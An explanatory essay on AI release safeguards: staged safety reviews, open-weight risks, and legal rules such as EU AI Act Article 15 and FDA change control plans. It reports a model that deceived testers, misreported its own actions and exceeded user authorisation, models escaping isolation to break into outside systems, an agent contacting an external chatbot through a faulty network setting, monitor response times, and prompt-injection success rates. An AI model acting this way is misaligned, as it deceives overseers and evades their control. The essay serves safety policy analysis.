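Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or drop the release. The middle stage resembles a shadow deployment, except that the model's actions take effect. Staff give the model access to the internet, internal messages and source code, with the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. OpenAI reviews the alarms from this stage before a wider release. It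 also tests the most capable models with outside evaluators and reserves some abilities for vetted users through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists.

OpenAI had already held a model back on 28 September, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Delay suits this kind of failure because the requests were harmless and the danger lay in how the model carried them out. Blocking more requests with a wider safety margin would not have helped much, and neither would vetting users.

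Independent academics welcomed the decision but not the way OpenAI reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues that such choices need independent oversight rather than a company's voluntary process. He also warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and notes that OpenAI has not published enough to judge how likely this model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but objects to a private firm deciding alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

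Holding a model back also leaves a model that may be dangerous on the developer's own computers. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) cites Anthropic's view that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Release criteria therefore come too late to prevent some failures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from repeated trial and reward. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind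 the aviation industry uses.

In a second escape, on 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It has built a central switch that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch shortens only the last step of a withdrawal, and in September most of the time went into the earlier steps.

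These measures cause delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the new safety documentation slows releases. But the evidence that the reviews work comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself. The cancelled release is the best sign that the reviews can change a decision.

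### When the weights are public

Every option so far assumes that the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the trained parameters people need to run the model on their own machines. Whoever runs the model then decides whether a classifier screens its requests and answers, and an attacker will leave the classifier out. The developer can't monitor logs or close accounts. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

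Only the model itself remains, so the defence shifts to training. A developer can, for example, remove material on cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and the developer's previous model scored 35%.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Filtering doubles the share of tasks that the model fails, from 10% to 20%, so it clearly has an effect. But the filtered model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the general improvement between the two models is several times larger than the effect of filtering. Filtering is unlikely to remove hacking ability altogether, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. It might work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. METR's template, with its condition about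 chemical and biological data, seems to rest on a similar idea.

An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further and restore some of what the developer left out. A release criterion for open weights should therefore include a test in which a red team trains the released weights further, using its own data and a stated amount of computing. The score before this training measures what a casual user gets, and the score afterwards is closer to what a determined attacker gets.

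Public weights also affect honest users. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests whether malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document can take control of a model that reads it. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports success rates of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose weights are not public, and 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia. Open models were generally more vulnerable. A company that hosts one has to add its own classifiers, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter argues that it also needs to know the model is reasonably safe by default. Because these attacks target the user, their success rates are weak evidence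 of how readily a model would help a hacker.

The developer can at least delay the irreversible step by offering the model as a service before publishing the weights. Outsiders then have some time to find failures while the developer can still act on them. A few days may not be enough. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the US government within three days, but Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks to agree on a fix.

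### What the law asks

The most direct legal requirement for classifiers is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, border control and the safety parts of many regulated products. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

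The article sets no maximum miss rate, so a provider has to justify the rate it considers appropriate. A failure map, along with a criterion written before the tests, would be natural evidence to offer. The invoice classifier would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's credit-scoring model would.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many older guides still give the original date, so providers should plan by the one in the amended Act.

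Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models that the Act covers. Whether it applies depends on legal thresholds for the computing used in training, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such threshold.

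The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15, although the export controls on Fable 5 showed that its government can stop a release through other laws. Each retraining of a defended classifier changes the product, a problem that US rules for medical devices address. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but since 2022 US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a further application if it follows the plan.

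A manufacturer of software that finds tumours in scans might, for instance, get advance approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the new version misses no more tumours in any group of patients than the old one. The manufacturer can respond to a newly discovered failure condition without a fresh application only if its original plan described that kind of retraining and the tests the new version has to pass.
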